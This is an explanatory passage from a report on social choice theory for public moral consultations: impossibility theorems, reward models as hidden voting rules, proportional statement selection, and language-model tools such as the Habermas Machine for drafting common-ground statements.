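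We can split G into two parts, giving one part Group 1's ranking from the table, the other part Group 2's, and everyone outside G Group 3's. All of G puts kindness above autonomy, so the result does too. If the result also puts honesty above autonomy, the part with Group 1's ranking has prevailed against everyone else. If it doesn't, honesty must come below kindness, and the part with Group 2's ranking has prevailed against everyone else. Either way, a smaller set is decisive. Repeating the split eventually leaves one person, who is a dictator.

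A cleverer formula can't avoid this, so every method has to give something up:

| Method | What people supply | What the method gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Majority votes on pairs | Rankings | Social ordering |
| Borda count | Rankings | Independence |
| Pooled agreement | Votes on each statement | None of the five, if "agree" means the same to everyone |
| Lowest rate among parties fixed in advance | Votes on each statement | None of the five, on the same assumption |
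| Polis's product, averages over splits, Community Notes | Votes or ratings | Independence |

The methods in the last row can't easily satisfy independence. To measure agreement between people who otherwise disagree, a score has to use their views on other matters, unless the organiser supplies the groups. In Polis, new votes on statement R can redraw the groups and change the order of P and Q, even if nobody changes their vote on P or Q. Blair and colleagues' pairwise disagreement can also violate weak Pareto. If everyone votes identically on every statement, a statement's supporters never disagree with each other, so a statement everyone accepts scores zero, the same as one everyone rejects.

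Giving up independence is easier to defend than the condition's name suggests. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports an argument by Gerry Mackie about the US presidential election of 2000. Voters' opinions of Abraham Lincoln were irrelevant to the choice between George W. Bush and Al Gore, but Arrow's condition also excludes their opinions of Ralph Nader, who was on the ballot. Without independence, however, people can change the order of two statements in a consultation by adding or attacking a third.

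Arrow's theorem does not apply to pooled agreement because votes on separate statements record whether people accept each one, which rankings do not. Late in life, Arrow acknowledged that letting voters grade the options changes the problem. Michel Balinski and Rida Laraki have developed a voting method that ranks options by their median grade. But if people's thresholds for each grade differ widely, grades carry no more information than rankings, and a closely related theorem applies. A ministry that relies on agreement rates should therefore tell participants whether "agree" means "I am convinced" or "I can live with this".

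Relaxing the other conditions helps less. Allan Gibbard examined rules that don't require ties to carry over, so honesty can rank above autonomy even if both tie with kindness. He proved that any such rule that meets Arrow's other conditions gives some group the power to set any ranking its members agree on, and lets each member block any ranking they oppose. If the group includes everyone, the rule is fair, but it ranks one value above another only when nobody prefers the opposite.

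### The voting rule inside reward models

Developers of language models often apply one of these rules without describing it as a vote. People compare pairs of answers, and the developers fit a reward model, which gives each answer a score r. The usual formula is

chance that a person prefers answer x to answer y = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(x) − r(y)))

Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that when people disagree, the scores that best fit their pairwise judgments would, under two conditions, rank the answers exactly as the Borda count does, by average win rate. The developers would have to know the true share of people who prefer each answer in every pair, and be able to give each answer any score. At the best fit, each answer's predicted average win rate would then equal its real one, and a higher score would always mean a higher predicted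 rate. Some developers replace the conflicting judgments on each pair with the majority's before fitting, and the ranking then follows Copeland's rule, which counts how many pairwise majority votes each answer wins.

The Borda count tends to favour answers that most people find acceptable over answers that divide them, which sounds useful for finding common ground. Critics object that it favours bland answers. It is also sensitive to near-copies. Suppose 60 people prefer a frank answer to a gentle one, and 40 prefer the gentle one. The frank answer wins by 160 points to 140. Now add a paraphrase of the gentle answer that everyone ranks just below the original:

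| | Frank | Gentle | Paraphrase of gentle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 people | 3 points | 2 points | 1 point |
| 40 people | 1 point | 3 points | 2 points |
| Total | 220 | 240 | 140 |

The gentle answer now wins, although nobody has changed their mind about the two original answers. This could happen in practice, because language models produce many answers that differ only in wording. The size of the effect in a deployed system is harder to estimate, because real reward models learn from few comparisons and must generalise to answers that nobody has compared.

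### Accepted premises, rejected conclusion

Judgments that depend on one another create a different problem. Suppose a doctor hides a bad prognosis from a patient. Everyone accepts that this is wrong if it harms someone and the harm was not consented to, and that otherwise it isn't wrong. Three equal groups judge the case as follows:

| | It harms someone | Any harm was not consented to | It is wrong |
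|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Group 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Group 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Group 2 believes that the patient had asked not to hear bad news, and Group 3 believes that a few calm weeks did the patient no harm. Each group is consistent, but most groups accept each premise and most reject the conclusion that follows from the two together. Legal scholars noticed the problem in courts with several judges, and philosophers call it the discursive dilemma.

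List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, proved that the fault isn't specific to majority voting. They assume that each person's judgments are complete (the person accepts every claim or its negation), consistent, and closed under logic, so that the person also accepts whatever follows. They then require three things of the rule:

- Universal domain: it works for every combination of such judgments.
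- Anonymity: it doesn't matter who holds which judgments.
- Systematicity: it treats all claims alike, so two claims with the same supporters get the same verdict.

No rule that meets these conditions always produces collective judgments that are complete, consistent and closed under logic.

In the example, exactly two thirds of the people accept each of three claims: "it harms someone", "any harm was not consented to" and "it is not wrong". A rule that treats all people alike and all claims alike must give the three claims the same verdict. If it accepts them all, it contradicts itself. If it rejects them all, completeness requires it to accept "it is wrong", which implies the first two claims it rejected. The argument doesn't depend on majority voting, so it applies equally to a rule that requires 60% or 90% support.

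Most ways around this problem treat some claims differently from others. In a premise-based procedure, the ministry votes only on harm and consent and derives the verdict that the doctor acted wrongly. In a conclusion-based procedure, it votes only on wrongness, and the doctor is cleared. The premise-based procedure gives the ministry reasons for its verdict, but very few voters may agree with that verdict. List and Pettit describe three workers deciding whether to give up a pay rise to fund a guard against electrocution. Each would do so only if the danger is serious, the guard works and the loss is bearable. Each worker doubts a different one of these premises, so each premise has majority support, but all three reject the sacrifice.

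The premise-based procedure also requires agreement on which claims are the premises. Someone who is sure that the doctor did nothing wrong may conclude that there was no real harm, reasoning from verdict to premise. In ethics, people often trust their verdict on a case more than any principle, so the choice of premises becomes part of the dispute.

A high threshold avoids the contradiction by leaving some questions open. With k claims, counting a claim and its negation as one, the rule would accept only those supported by more than (k − 1)/k of the people. Fewer than 1/k of the people then reject each accepted claim, so at least one person accepts them all. That person's judgments are consistent, so the accepted claims can't contradict one another. With three claims the threshold is two thirds. None of the claims in the doctor's case has more support than that, so the ministry would get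 no verdict.

The same reasoning shows how far a list of popular statements can be read as a single outlook. Konya and colleagues' statements each had at least 84% support on both sides. If everyone voted on all of them, at least one person on each side must accept all of any six statements, since 84% is just above 5/6. This is not guaranteed for seven. For 54 statements, the number in the Seattle consultation, the guarantee would require about 98% support for each statement.

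### Counting groups instead of people

Suppose fifteen people in three groups of five vote on whether a doctor may help a patient to die. Two groups vote 3–2 in favour and the third votes 5–0 against. Most groups say yes, but nine of the fifteen people say no. If the six supporters were instead split among the groups as five, one and none, most groups would say no. With many large groups, a proposal can win most of them with the support of just over a quarter of the people.

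Parties that redraw voting districts to exploit this are gerrymandering. Mori (2026), in *The Impossibility of a Gerrymander-Proof Representative Democracy*, asks whether any rule for combining rankings is immune. He uses a condition called representative consistency, which compares a direct vote with a vote in two stages. In the first stage, the rule produces a verdict for each group. In the second, the same rule combines these verdicts, counting each one as many times as the group has members. The final result must equal the direct one however people are divided:

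f(everyone) = f(verdict of group 1, repeated once per member; verdict of group 2, repeated once per member; and so on)

Mori proves that with four or more options, no rule satisfies this condition together with weak Pareto, anonymity and neutrality (treating all options alike). The proof assumes that the rule must work for any finite group drawn from an unlimited supply of people. Adding information about how people rank gambles between the options doesn't help. The impossibility then holds with three or more options.

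With only two options, one rule survives. It declares a tie unless everyone has the same preference. To see why a two-to-one majority can't win, suppose that it could:

1. Two yes votes and two no votes must tie, since the rule treats people and options alike.
2. Put the two yes votes and one of the no votes in a group. By assumption the group's verdict is yes, and it counts three times. Three yes votes and one no vote must therefore tie too.
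3. Now take four yes votes and two no votes. Two groups of two yes and one no both say yes, so the result is yes.
4. Divide the same six people into a group of three yes and one no, and a group of one yes and one no. Both groups tie, so the result is a tie, which contradicts step 3.

When a method finds opinion groups first and aggregates second, its result can depend on how the groups are drawn. If the ministry used the same rule to reach a verdict within each group and to combine those verdicts, Mori's theorem would apply, and the outcome would sometimes depend on the clustering unless the ministry gave up one of the other conditions. The theorem doesn't cover Polis, which multiplies rates of agreement instead of combining verdicts, but the earlier example in which splitting a group reversed the order of two statements shows the same weakness. Pooled agreement doesn't depend on the clustering,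 because averaging the groups' rates by size always gives the overall rate, but it ignores the groups altogether. Averaging over splits has no fixed groups to redraw, but its result depends on the list of statements.

Clustering can move the boundaries between groups by accident, which can change the result even if nobody intends a gerrymander. A ministry that counts groups should therefore publish the headcount beside the result.

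### Comparing how strongly people care

The aggregation rules covered by Arrow's theorem receive only rankings, so they can't take account of one person caring much more than another. *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being* (Blackorby and Bossert, 2004) argues that the most promising way around the theorem is to use richer information about people's well-being. But Sen proved that measuring the strength of each person's preferences doesn't remove the impossibility unless those strengths can be compared between people.

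The ministry's vote matrix doesn't record how much participants care about R (a doctor may help a patient to die), so no rule can determine from the votes alone whether accepting or rejecting R satisfies more preference in total. Of the hundred participants, 56 accept R and 44 reject it. If they all care equally, accepting R satisfies more preference. If the opponents care v times as much as the supporters, the totals are 56 for accepting and 44v for rejecting, so rejecting R does better once v exceeds about 1.27. Harry Brighouse and Marc Fleurbaey have shown that, in general, the rule that maximises the total weights each person's vote in proportion to their stake.

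John Harsanyi showed in 1955 that if individuals and society all rank risky prospects by their expected value, and society respects unanimous preferences, then society's ranking must come from a weighted sum of individual ones. This theorem is sometimes read as a solution, but it doesn't specify the weights, which the ministry lacks.

One proposal is to rescale everyone's preferences so that each person's worst option counts as 0 and their best as 1. When R is the only question, this is ordinary majority voting, because the doctor who would resign over R and the teacher who leans slightly against it both score 0 if R passes and 1 if it fails. With more options, the rule does record the relative strength of each person's own preferences, but it still assumes that everyone's best and worst options are equally far apart. That assumption is a choice to give people equal influence, not a measurement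 of how much they care. The rule also fails Mori's test. If one person favours a proposal, one is indifferent and one opposes it, the result is a tie, but grouping the indifferent person with the supporter turns their joint verdict into two votes in favour.

Moral judgments raise a further difficulty that better measurement wouldn't remove. Many opponents of R are claiming that assisted dying is wrong, not that it would make their own lives worse. Adding up welfare across people has a long philosophical tradition, but it isn't clear why a moral claim should count for more because its supporters feel it more intensely. A rule that worked this way would reward fanaticism. A ministry can reasonably collect importance ratings to learn which disagreements hurt people most, without using them as voting weights.

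### Voting tactically

The rules discussed so far assume that people answer sincerely, which is risky. Gibbard and Satterthwaite independently proved in the 1970s that if a rule picks one winner from people's rankings of three or more options, and each option can win, then either the rule is a dictatorship or someone can sometimes get a result they prefer by misreporting their ranking.

The Borda count makes it easy to gain by misreporting a ranking. Suppose one person ranks honesty first, then kindness, autonomy and loyalty, while two others rank kindness first, then honesty, autonomy and loyalty. With four points for first place, down to one for last, kindness beats honesty by 11 points to 10. If the first person falsely ranks kindness last, kindness drops to 9 points and honesty wins. The group's order of honesty and kindness changes even though no individual's does, so the count also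 violates independence of irrelevant alternatives. When critics raised the problem of misreporting, Borda is said to have replied that his scheme was for honest people. Ramon Llull and Nicholas of Cusa, who had recommended similar methods centuries earlier, wanted voters to swear oaths first.

People can also vote tactically on separate statements once they know that the ministry will act on the top one. Q leads P by 76% to 75% on pooled agreement, so two people who accept both but care more about P could put P first by rejecting Q. If statements are ranked by their lowest rate in any group, P leads with 75% in each group against Q's 40% in B, and 22 members of A would have to reject P dishonestly to bring its lowest rate below Q's. So many are needed mostly because the margin is wide, and a small group that voted together could easily manipulate the lowest rate.

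The premise-based procedure has a weakness too, because it can reward people for misreporting their beliefs. In the case of the hidden prognosis, Group 2 thinks the doctor caused harm but did nothing wrong. If its members falsely deny the harm, only a third of the people will say the doctor caused harm, and the procedure will deliver the verdict Group 2 wants. The ministry would then have a false record of what people believe about harm, which could matter more than the verdict.

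People have less reason to vote tactically when they don't know which formula the ministry will use or how others are voting. But keeping the formula secret reduces trust, so hiding the running totals is the better precaution.

### Where the difficulties disappear

Arrow's theorem and the discursive dilemma both depend on the rule having to accept any combination of views. If opinions have enough structure, majority voting works.

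The best-known structure is single-peakedness. The options lie along a line, and each person has a favourite and likes other options less the further they are from it in either direction. Suppose five people are asked how long a patient should have to wait between asking for help to die and receiving it, and they answer 0, 10, 14, 30 and 60 days. If their preferences are single-peaked, majority votes between pairs of options can't form a cycle, and 14 days beats every alternative. Duncan Black proved in 1948 that this holds for any odd number of people, and that the winner is always the median person's favourite.

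The median also resists exaggeration. The person who wants 30 days gains nothing by claiming to want 66, because the median stays at 14. If the ministry used the average instead, the same claim would raise the result from 22.8 days to the 30 that person wants.

Morreau (2025) points out in *Notes to Arrow's Theorem* that the rotated rankings of honesty, kindness and autonomy aren't single-peaked on any line. When three options lie on a line, nobody with single-peaked preferences puts the middle one last, but here each value comes last for somebody. Sen found a weaker condition that still prevents cycles. Among any three options, there must be one that nobody ranks first, one that nobody ranks second, or one that nobody ranks last.

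This condition covers some moral disputes that aren't single-peaked. Suppose the law could permit assisted dying, ban it, or keep it illegal but unpunished. Some people prefer a ban, then the unpunished version, then permission. Others prefer permission, then the unpunished version, then a ban. A third group prefers permission but would rather have a clear ban than a law that nobody enforces. Each option is someone's last choice, so no ordering of the options along a line makes everyone's preferences single-peaked. But nobody ranks the unpunished version first, so the condition holds. Nobody ranks a compromise in Zanetti's sense first either, so majority voting over three options can't produce a cycle if one of them is such a compromise.

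*A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions* (List, 2002) introduced the matching condition for connected judgments, called unidimensional alignment. It must be possible to line people up so that, for every claim, those who accept it all stand on one side of those who reject it. With an odd number of people, the majority's judgments are then those of the person in the middle, so they are consistent if that person's judgments are. The three groups judging the hidden prognosis can't be lined up this way. Only Group 1 accepts "it is wrong", so it would have to stand at one end. The group in the middle would then reject a premise that the groups at both ends accept.

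Whether moral opinion has these structures depends on the question. The options for a waiting period, a time limit on abortion or a level of tax fall along an obvious line, and most people will probably dislike an option more the further it is from the one they prefer. Priorities among values don't fall along such a line, and votes on many issues at once may not fit one well either, as the Uber consultation and Community Notes showed.

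Discussion may help. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some theorists think that deliberation leads people to see a dispute in the same terms, even if they still disagree about the answer. Experiments with deliberative polls, which record people's preferences before and after group discussion, fit this idea, but they weren't specifically about moral opinion. Polarization could have a similar effect. If opinions on separate issues line up along a single scale, as they may have in the United States, majority judgments become more coherent while the two sides have less in common.

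A ministry only needs to know whether these problems arise in its own case. Once it has people's rankings, it can work out the majority result for every pair of options and see whether a cycle appears. It can also check whether the judgments that won a majority are consistent. If they are, the theorems give it no reason to distrust the result. It should still announce before the vote what it will do if the judgments are inconsistent, because afterwards everyone will know which remedy favours which side.

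## Reporting several positions instead of one

On some questions, there is nothing to put on a shared list. Only 5% of the ministry's group B accept R (a doctor may help a patient to die), and only 10% of group A accept S (ending a patient's life is always wrong). The ministry can still publish a proportional set, a short list of statements chosen to include some of the views of every sizeable like-minded group. The idea comes from elections in which parties win seats in proportion to their votes, with statements taking the place of candidates.

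A list of the most popular statements can leave out a large group. Suppose 51 of a hundred people accept one set of five statements and the other 49 accept a different five. A list of the top five would contain only the larger bloc's statements. Halpern, Kehne and colleagues (2022), in *Representation with Incomplete Votes*, use this split to criticise the list of best-supported statements that Polis displays. Ranking by group-aware consensus would produce the same list, since the larger bloc's statements would each score 0.0192 and the smaller bloc's 0.0185. Polis also shows statements typical of each opinion group, which often helps but doesn't guarantee that every large group is represented.

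### How large a group must be to claim a place

With n people and k places on the list, there are n/k people for each place, or 20 here. In 2017 Haris Aziz and colleagues, who were studying committee elections, used this number to define a condition called justified representation. Whenever at least n/k people all accept some statement, the list must include a statement that at least one of them accepts. In this example, a list fails the condition if at least 20 of the hundred people accept the same statement but none of them accepts anything on the list.

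To check a list, the ministry can set aside everyone who accepts something on it and see whether any statement has 20 or more supporters among the rest. If one does, the list fails. The majority's five statements fail because the 49 people who remain agree on five others. Replacing one of the majority's statements with one of those five is enough for the list to pass.

That is weak protection for nearly half the participants. It is weaker still when views overlap, since 20 people who agree on a statement lose their claim if one of them accepts any other statement on the list. Aziz and colleagues therefore defined a stronger condition, extended justified representation. For every whole number ℓ up to k, a group of at least ℓ × n/k people who share at least ℓ statements must include someone who accepts at least ℓ statements on the list. Each bloc here has more than 40 members and shares five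 statements, so each must get at least two places, and the fifth can go to either. A related condition applies to the group's average instead of to one member. If at least (ℓ + 1) × n/k people share ℓ statements, they must accept an average of ℓ statements on the list.

Popular statements can satisfy justified representation without revealing any disagreement. In the ministry's consultation, everyone in A accepts Q (refusing treatment) and 30 of the 40 people in B accept P (pain relief). At most ten people reject both, so any list of five that includes P and Q passes, even if it doesn't mention assisted dying. Halpern and colleagues removed comments with more than 60% approval from their test data for this reason. The ministry should likewise report widely accepted statements separately and choose the proportional set from the rest.

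### Choosing a set step by step

Suppose twelve people vote on seven statements and the ministry has room for four, so three people can claim a place.

- a: Doctors may help terminally ill adults to die.
- b: Public health insurance should pay for this.
- c: A two-day waiting period is long enough.
- d: Nurses may help as well as doctors.
- e: The law should ban all such help.
- f: Relatives may help, but doctors may not.
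- g: The law should not regulate dying at all.

| People | Statements they accept |
|---|---|
| Persons 1 to 6 | a, b, c, d |
| Person 7 | a, b |
| Persons 8, 9 and 10 | e |
| Person 11 | f |
| Person 12 | g |

The four most popular statements are a, b, c and d. They fail, because persons 8 to 10 all accept e and nothing on the list. A simple greedy method avoids this:

1. Choose the statement with the most supporters. Statements a and b tie with seven each, so take a and set aside persons 1 to 7.
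2. Choose the statement with the most supporters among the other five people. This is e, with three.
3. Two people remain and they share nothing, so f and g fill the last two places.

The greedy method always satisfies justified representation. If three people who shared a statement were still waiting at the end, the method must have set aside at least three people in every round, because it always takes the most popular statement among the people left. After four rounds it would have set aside all twelve, leaving nobody waiting.

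But the list a, e, f, g gives persons 11 and 12 one place each, while the seven supporters of a share only one. Those seven are enough people for two places and agree on both a and b, so the list fails the extended condition.

Proportional approval voting corrects this with a score. A person who accepts one statement on the list adds 1 to the score, a second adds ½, a third ⅓, and so on. Finding the list with the highest score is computationally hard, but a method that swaps one statement at a time meets the same conditions:

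| List | Score |
|---|---|
| a, b, c, d (the most popular) | 6 × (1 + ½ + ⅓ + ¼) + 1.5 = 14 |
| a, b, c, e (after swapping d for e) | 6 × (1 + ½ + ⅓) + 1.5 + 3 = 15.5 |

Swapping c for f would now lose 2 points and gain 1. No other swap raises the score, so the method stops. Halpern and colleagues also prove a quick test for any list, however an organiser chose it. If no additional statement would raise the score by n/k or more, the list satisfies both the extended condition and the condition on averages. Here n/k is 3, and another statement could add at most 1.5 to the list a, b, c, e, so it passes. The greedy list doesn't pass, because b would add 3.5.

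Persons 11 and 12 accept nothing on the proportional list, while all twelve people accept something on the greedy one. Whether that is a fault in the proportional list depends on what "representative" means. Grossi (2026), in *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation*, distinguishes proportionality from coverage, which aims for as many people as possible to accept at least one listed statement. Coverage suits a ministry that wants to know which views exist, while proportionality is better for showing how much support they have.

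Neither method detects paraphrases. If b and c were rewordings of a, three of the four places on the proportional list would go to the same claim, so the organiser should merge duplicates before choosing.

### When people have seen only a few statements

The examples assume that everyone has voted on everything. In the Uber consultation, however, Halpern and colleagues report that participants voted on an average of 10.57 of the 197 comments, or about 5%.

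Missing votes matter more here than for pooled agreement, because the method depends on which statements have the same supporters. Suppose half the people accept only statement 1, the other half accept only statements 2 and 3, and the list has two places. Statement 1 has to be on the list to represent the first half. But all three statements have 50% support, and nothing distinguishes them until the same person votes on two of them. An analyst who picked two of the three at random would leave out statement 1 a third of the time. With hundreds of statements on the platform, few people will see the right pair.

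Halpern and colleagues prove that any plan that fixes in advance which statements to show fails for this reason. For a list of two statements, the number of voters needed grows at least with the square of the total number of statements. For some longer lists, it grows at least with the eleventh power, so doubling the total would multiply the voters needed by about 2,000.

Their algorithm adapts while people are voting. Each newcomer votes on the statements currently on the list and on some possible replacements, and the algorithm makes a swap once the votes show it would raise the score. The number of voters needed then grows only slightly faster than the number of statements. The worst-case guarantee still requires far more voters than a real consultation could recruit. With 100 statements, five places on the list and 20 votes per person, their formula requires about 2.2 billion voters for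 95% certainty, or about 6.5 million if the guarantee covers only groups twice the usual size.

Real opinions are easier to work with than the worst case. Halpern and colleagues simulated the process on 13 Polis datasets with between 87 and 1,000 voters, each casting 20 votes, and lists of five, seven or ten comments. A refined version of the algorithm, which reuses earlier votes and shows promising comments more often, passed the quick test in 83% of cases. A list of the most popular comments passed in only 62%, even with access to every vote. Failing the test doesn't prove that a list is unrepresentative. The researchers also had to fill in most of the votes with predictions before running the simulations.

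They also combined votes from two Reddit forums, r/politics and r/Conservative, and selected ten comments. About a quarter of the voters approved of at most one of the ten most popular comments. When proportional approval voting chose the ten using all the votes, fewer than 10% of voters approved of at most one. The majority did less well under this method, since the share of voters who approved of seven or more comments fell from about 60% with the popular list to about 40% with the proportional one.

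To use the adaptive method, an organiser needs to control which statements people see and set a deadline for new ones, because a statement submitted late may not get enough votes for the guarantee to cover it.

### Letting a language model write the statements

A selection rule can choose only from statements that somebody has written. If twenty people hold the same view but nobody has written a statement they all accept, justified representation does not require the rule to represent them. *Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) uses a language model to write the missing statements and a selection rule to decide which people each statement has to satisfy. The Habermas Machine, by contrast, has a model write one statement for the whole group.

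Participants first describe their views in their own words. The process then relies on the model for two tasks, predicting how well a given statement would capture a given person's view, and writing a statement that a certain number of people would rate as highly as possible. With a hundred people and five places, it runs as follows:

1. Find the statement that 20 people would like best, judged by the least satisfied of the 20.
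2. Put it on the list, assign those 20 people to it, and set them aside.
3. Repeat with the remaining people until the list has five statements.

If the model did both tasks perfectly, the result would satisfy what Fish and colleagues call balanced justified representation. People are divided into equal blocs, and each bloc is assigned one statement from the list. There must be no group of 20 who would all rate some other statement at, say, 5 or higher while each rates their own assigned statement below 5. The other statement can be anything someone could write, not just one already submitted.

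To see why, suppose there were such a group, and look at the first round that set aside any of its members. All 20 were still available then, so the process could have chosen the statement they would all rate at 5 or higher. The statement it chose must have done at least as well, so everyone set aside in that round rated it at 5 or higher. At least one of them belonged to the group, which contradicts the assumption.

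Real models can process only a limited amount of text at once. Fish and colleagues prove that if the model can take input from only 16 of the hundred people at a time, no process can guarantee representation, however often it calls the model. But their proof uses an artificial case in which every small set of people has a statement that appeals only to them. If opinions have more structure, a random sample of participants is enough, and the sample size needed doesn't depend on the number of participants.

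In their experiment, 100 US residents wrote about abortion and rated five example statements on a seven-point scale from "very poorly" to "exceptionally". GPT-4o predicted ratings it hadn't seen with an average error of 0.93 points. When two ratings differed, it put them in the right order 86.7% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It was worse at working out which people could agree with one another. The researchers therefore had it score each person on 50 features drawn from summaries of the participants' answers, used clustering to find like-minded people, and had the model write statements for them. This method also uses clustering, but people later rate the resulting statements directly, which is a check that Polis's groups don't have.

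A new sample of 100 US residents then rated the five statements. Fish and colleagues matched each statement to a group of 20 people, and 84 of the 100 said that theirs captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally". Only one chose a rating below "well", the middle of the scale. This is impressive for such a divisive subject, though the best match out of five statements will suit anyone better than a single statement would. In another version of the study, on how far chatbots should adapt to their users, 93 of 100 participants felt "mostly" or "perfectly" represented. Later theoretical work allows for errors by the model, with a correspondingly weaker guarantee, and can set a total budget instead of a fixed number of statements.

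The selection rule is meant to prevent the bias that can affect ordinary summaries. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?*, which draws on 3,000 people's opinions about ten questions, warns that language models risk underrepresenting minority views when they summarise, and that the order of the contributions can bias the result. Grossi makes the more basic objection that nobody can in practice retrace the computation behind a model's output, so an organiser can't fully justify the result to a participant who disputes it. For high-stakes decisions, he would often prefer a transparent algorithm, even if it performs worse. A ministry could partly address his objection by letting the model draft statements and then having everyone vote on them, so that anyone could check the final selection by counting the votes.

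### A randomized trial, and summaries that don't contradict themselves

The most direct comparison with Polis is a master's thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, *The Efficacy of Different Analysis Algorithms for Summarizing Online Deliberations* (Venkat, 2024). Venkat ran a randomized trial with a nationally representative sample to compare Polis's clustering-based summary with one based on social choice and one based on argumentation theory. Participants judged how well the summaries represented their concerns, and the social-choice summary consistently did better than Polis's. Random assignment makes this good evidence that the summaries caused the difference, but it is only one trial, and a summary that makes people feel well represented may still be of little use to a minister. Venkat adds that the social-choice method needs more theoretical work before it fits real settings.

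In the other two approaches, the statements chosen to represent one group may contradict one another. The argumentation approach addresses this weakness. *Combining Voting and Abstract Argumentation to Understand Online Discussions* (Bernreiter, Maly and colleagues, 2024) describes one such method. Somebody marks which comments conflict, and the method finds sets of comments that form a consistent position and can answer every objection to it. It then chooses a few of these positions to represent the voters. If a person accepts three comments and the best-fitting position contains two of them, that person counts as two-thirds represented.

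They tried it on eight comments from a Polis consultation about electoral reform in Canada. The conflicts they marked allowed eight consistent positions. But seven voters had accepted one comment in favour of the existing electoral system along with all three in favour of proportional representation, a combination that no consistent position contains. Those voters may have been careless or seen merit on both sides. The method treats such votes as an imperfect sign of a coherent view. It also depends heavily on who marks the conflicts, and here the researchers marked them.

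### Combining representation with a search for common ground

An organiser can favour widely shared statements and still keep the set proportional. *Representative Ranking for Deliberation in the Public Sphere* (Revel, Milli and colleagues at Meta, 2025) proposes ranking comments on news sites and social media by any score the organiser chooses, provided that the top k satisfy justified representation. The paper defines the "price" of representation as the best total score without this condition divided by the best total with it.

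If the score is the lowest approval rate in any group, a representative list of ten comments may, in the worst case, achieve only a tenth of the total that an unrestricted list would. But suppose people fall into γ groups, fewer than the number of places k, and each group has at least one comment that all its members accept. One comment per group is then enough to make the list representative, and the organiser can fill the other places freely. The unrestricted total is therefore at most k / (k − γ) times the representative total, or 1.6 times for three groups and eight places.

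Revel and colleagues tested this on answers to ten questions about campus protests, from two Remesh sessions with about 300 participants each. For each question they selected eight comments, once with the condition and once without it, and counted the people who approved of none of the eight.

| Score | Approve of none, without the condition | Approve of none, with it | Average price |
|---|---|---|---|
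| Number of approvals | 18% | 5% | 1.05 |
| Lowest approval rate among left, centre and right | 15% | 4% | 1.06 |
| Classifier for qualities such as nuance and respect | 4% | 2% | 1.18 |

The second row matters most for finding shared values. Selecting comments by their lowest approval rate left 15% of participants with no selected comment they approved of, probably because many disagreements have little to do with left and right. Adding the condition reduced that to 4% and lowered the score by about 6%. The method never needed more than two comments to meet the condition, which left at least six of the eight places for the highest-scoring comments.

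These results rely on approvals that Remesh predicted for comments people hadn't voted on. The researchers also reranked old data and didn't show the new lists to anyone, so the effect on a live discussion is unknown.

### Several rankings instead of one

If people rank values instead of voting on statements, the ministry can publish a few rankings that together reflect everyone's. Halpern, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Proportionality in Ranking Compression*, study how to compress n rankings into k. They had AI developers in mind, who could train several reward models instead of forcing conflicting preferences into one.

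No single ranking can respect all three of the two-thirds majorities that formed a cycle: honesty over kindness, kindness over autonomy, and autonomy over honesty. Two rankings can do so between them:

- honesty, kindness, autonomy
- autonomy, honesty, kindness

Each of the three majority preferences appears in at least one of the published rankings. This is an example of pairwise proportionality, which requires that if at least t × n/k of the n people rank one value above another, at least t of the k published rankings do the same.

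Pairwise proportionality isn't always possible. The researchers prove that for any k of two or more, some sets of rankings rule it out once there are at least k + 2 people. It is always possible when preferences are single-peaked, as they probably are for a waiting period. Two other conditions can always be met. One preserves how often each value appears near the top. The other requires that if enough people rank the same few values above all others, a proportional number of the published rankings do too.

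In some cases, the ministry cannot meet any of these three conditions unless it publishes rankings that nobody submitted. It should therefore check that somebody holds each published ranking before describing the rankings as "positions people hold".

### The cost of showing every side

A proportional set can show a minister that R and S both have large followings, but the law can't both permit assisted dying and ban it. Similarly, parties that win seats in proportion to their support still have to vote on each bill. The set can also include a statement that four fifths of participants reject, which is another reason to print each group's support beside every statement.

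The length of the list also determines how large a group must be to count as sizeable. The ten participants who think taxes are already too high have no claim to a place on a list of five statements, but they do on a list of ten, and a group of five people would need a list of twenty. The organiser should fix the length before voting begins, because anyone who has seen the votes can choose a length that leaves a particular group out. A statement's content also makes no difference under these rules, so a large enough group can earn a place for a cruel one.

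Tactical voting is a particular concern when the vote is also meant to find shared values. A person who already accepts something on the list has less influence over the remaining places, so people can gain by rejecting a popular statement that will get on the list without their support. If many people did this, the most widely shared statements would appear to lose support. The ministry can reduce the temptation by measuring shared values in an earlier vote.

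The ministry could then report that most participants in both groups support N, its narrower statement on pain relief, and publish a proportional set on assisted dying beside it. People on each side would see their own position in print and learn how many others reject it. If the ministry has to legislate on assisted dying, it still needs an aggregation rule or a compromise that both groups can accept.

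## Drafting statements that several groups accept

Of the ministry's original statements, only P (good pain relief) won a majority in both groups. The ministry had to write a narrower version, N, before it could say what those majorities supported. Most participants write statements to express their own view, so the list may never include one that both groups would accept.

Human mediators draft statements that several groups accept, but they work slowly and with few people at a time. Since 2023, several teams have used language models for part of this work.

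### The Habermas Machine

The best-known system is the Habermas Machine from Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. It takes its name from the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who held that rational people who deliberate under ideal conditions will reach agreement. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, report experiments with 5,734 people in the UK, which they ran in 2023. The machine acts like a mediator who hears each party in private and then proposes a text. A group of about five people spends 15 minutes on each question:

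1. Each person privately writes a short opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. A language model drafts 16 possible group statements from these opinions.
3. A second model predicts how each person would rank the 16 drafts, given what that person wrote.
4. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings and picks a winner. The machine goes through steps 2 to 4 several times, and the members rank the winning drafts themselves.
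5. Each person privately criticises the top statement, and the machine uses the critiques to write revised statements.
6. The members rank the revisions and choose between the best revised statement and the best initial one.

The voting rule is the Schulze method, which compares drafts two at a time by majority. If the majorities form a cycle, stronger majorities override weaker ones. One model writes all the drafts, so some may be nearly identical, and the developers wanted a rule under which near-copies can't split the vote. In the earlier example, a paraphrase helped the gentle answer overtake the frank one under the Borda count. The Schulze method would keep the frank answer first, since 60 of the 100 people prefer it to both versions of the gentle answer.

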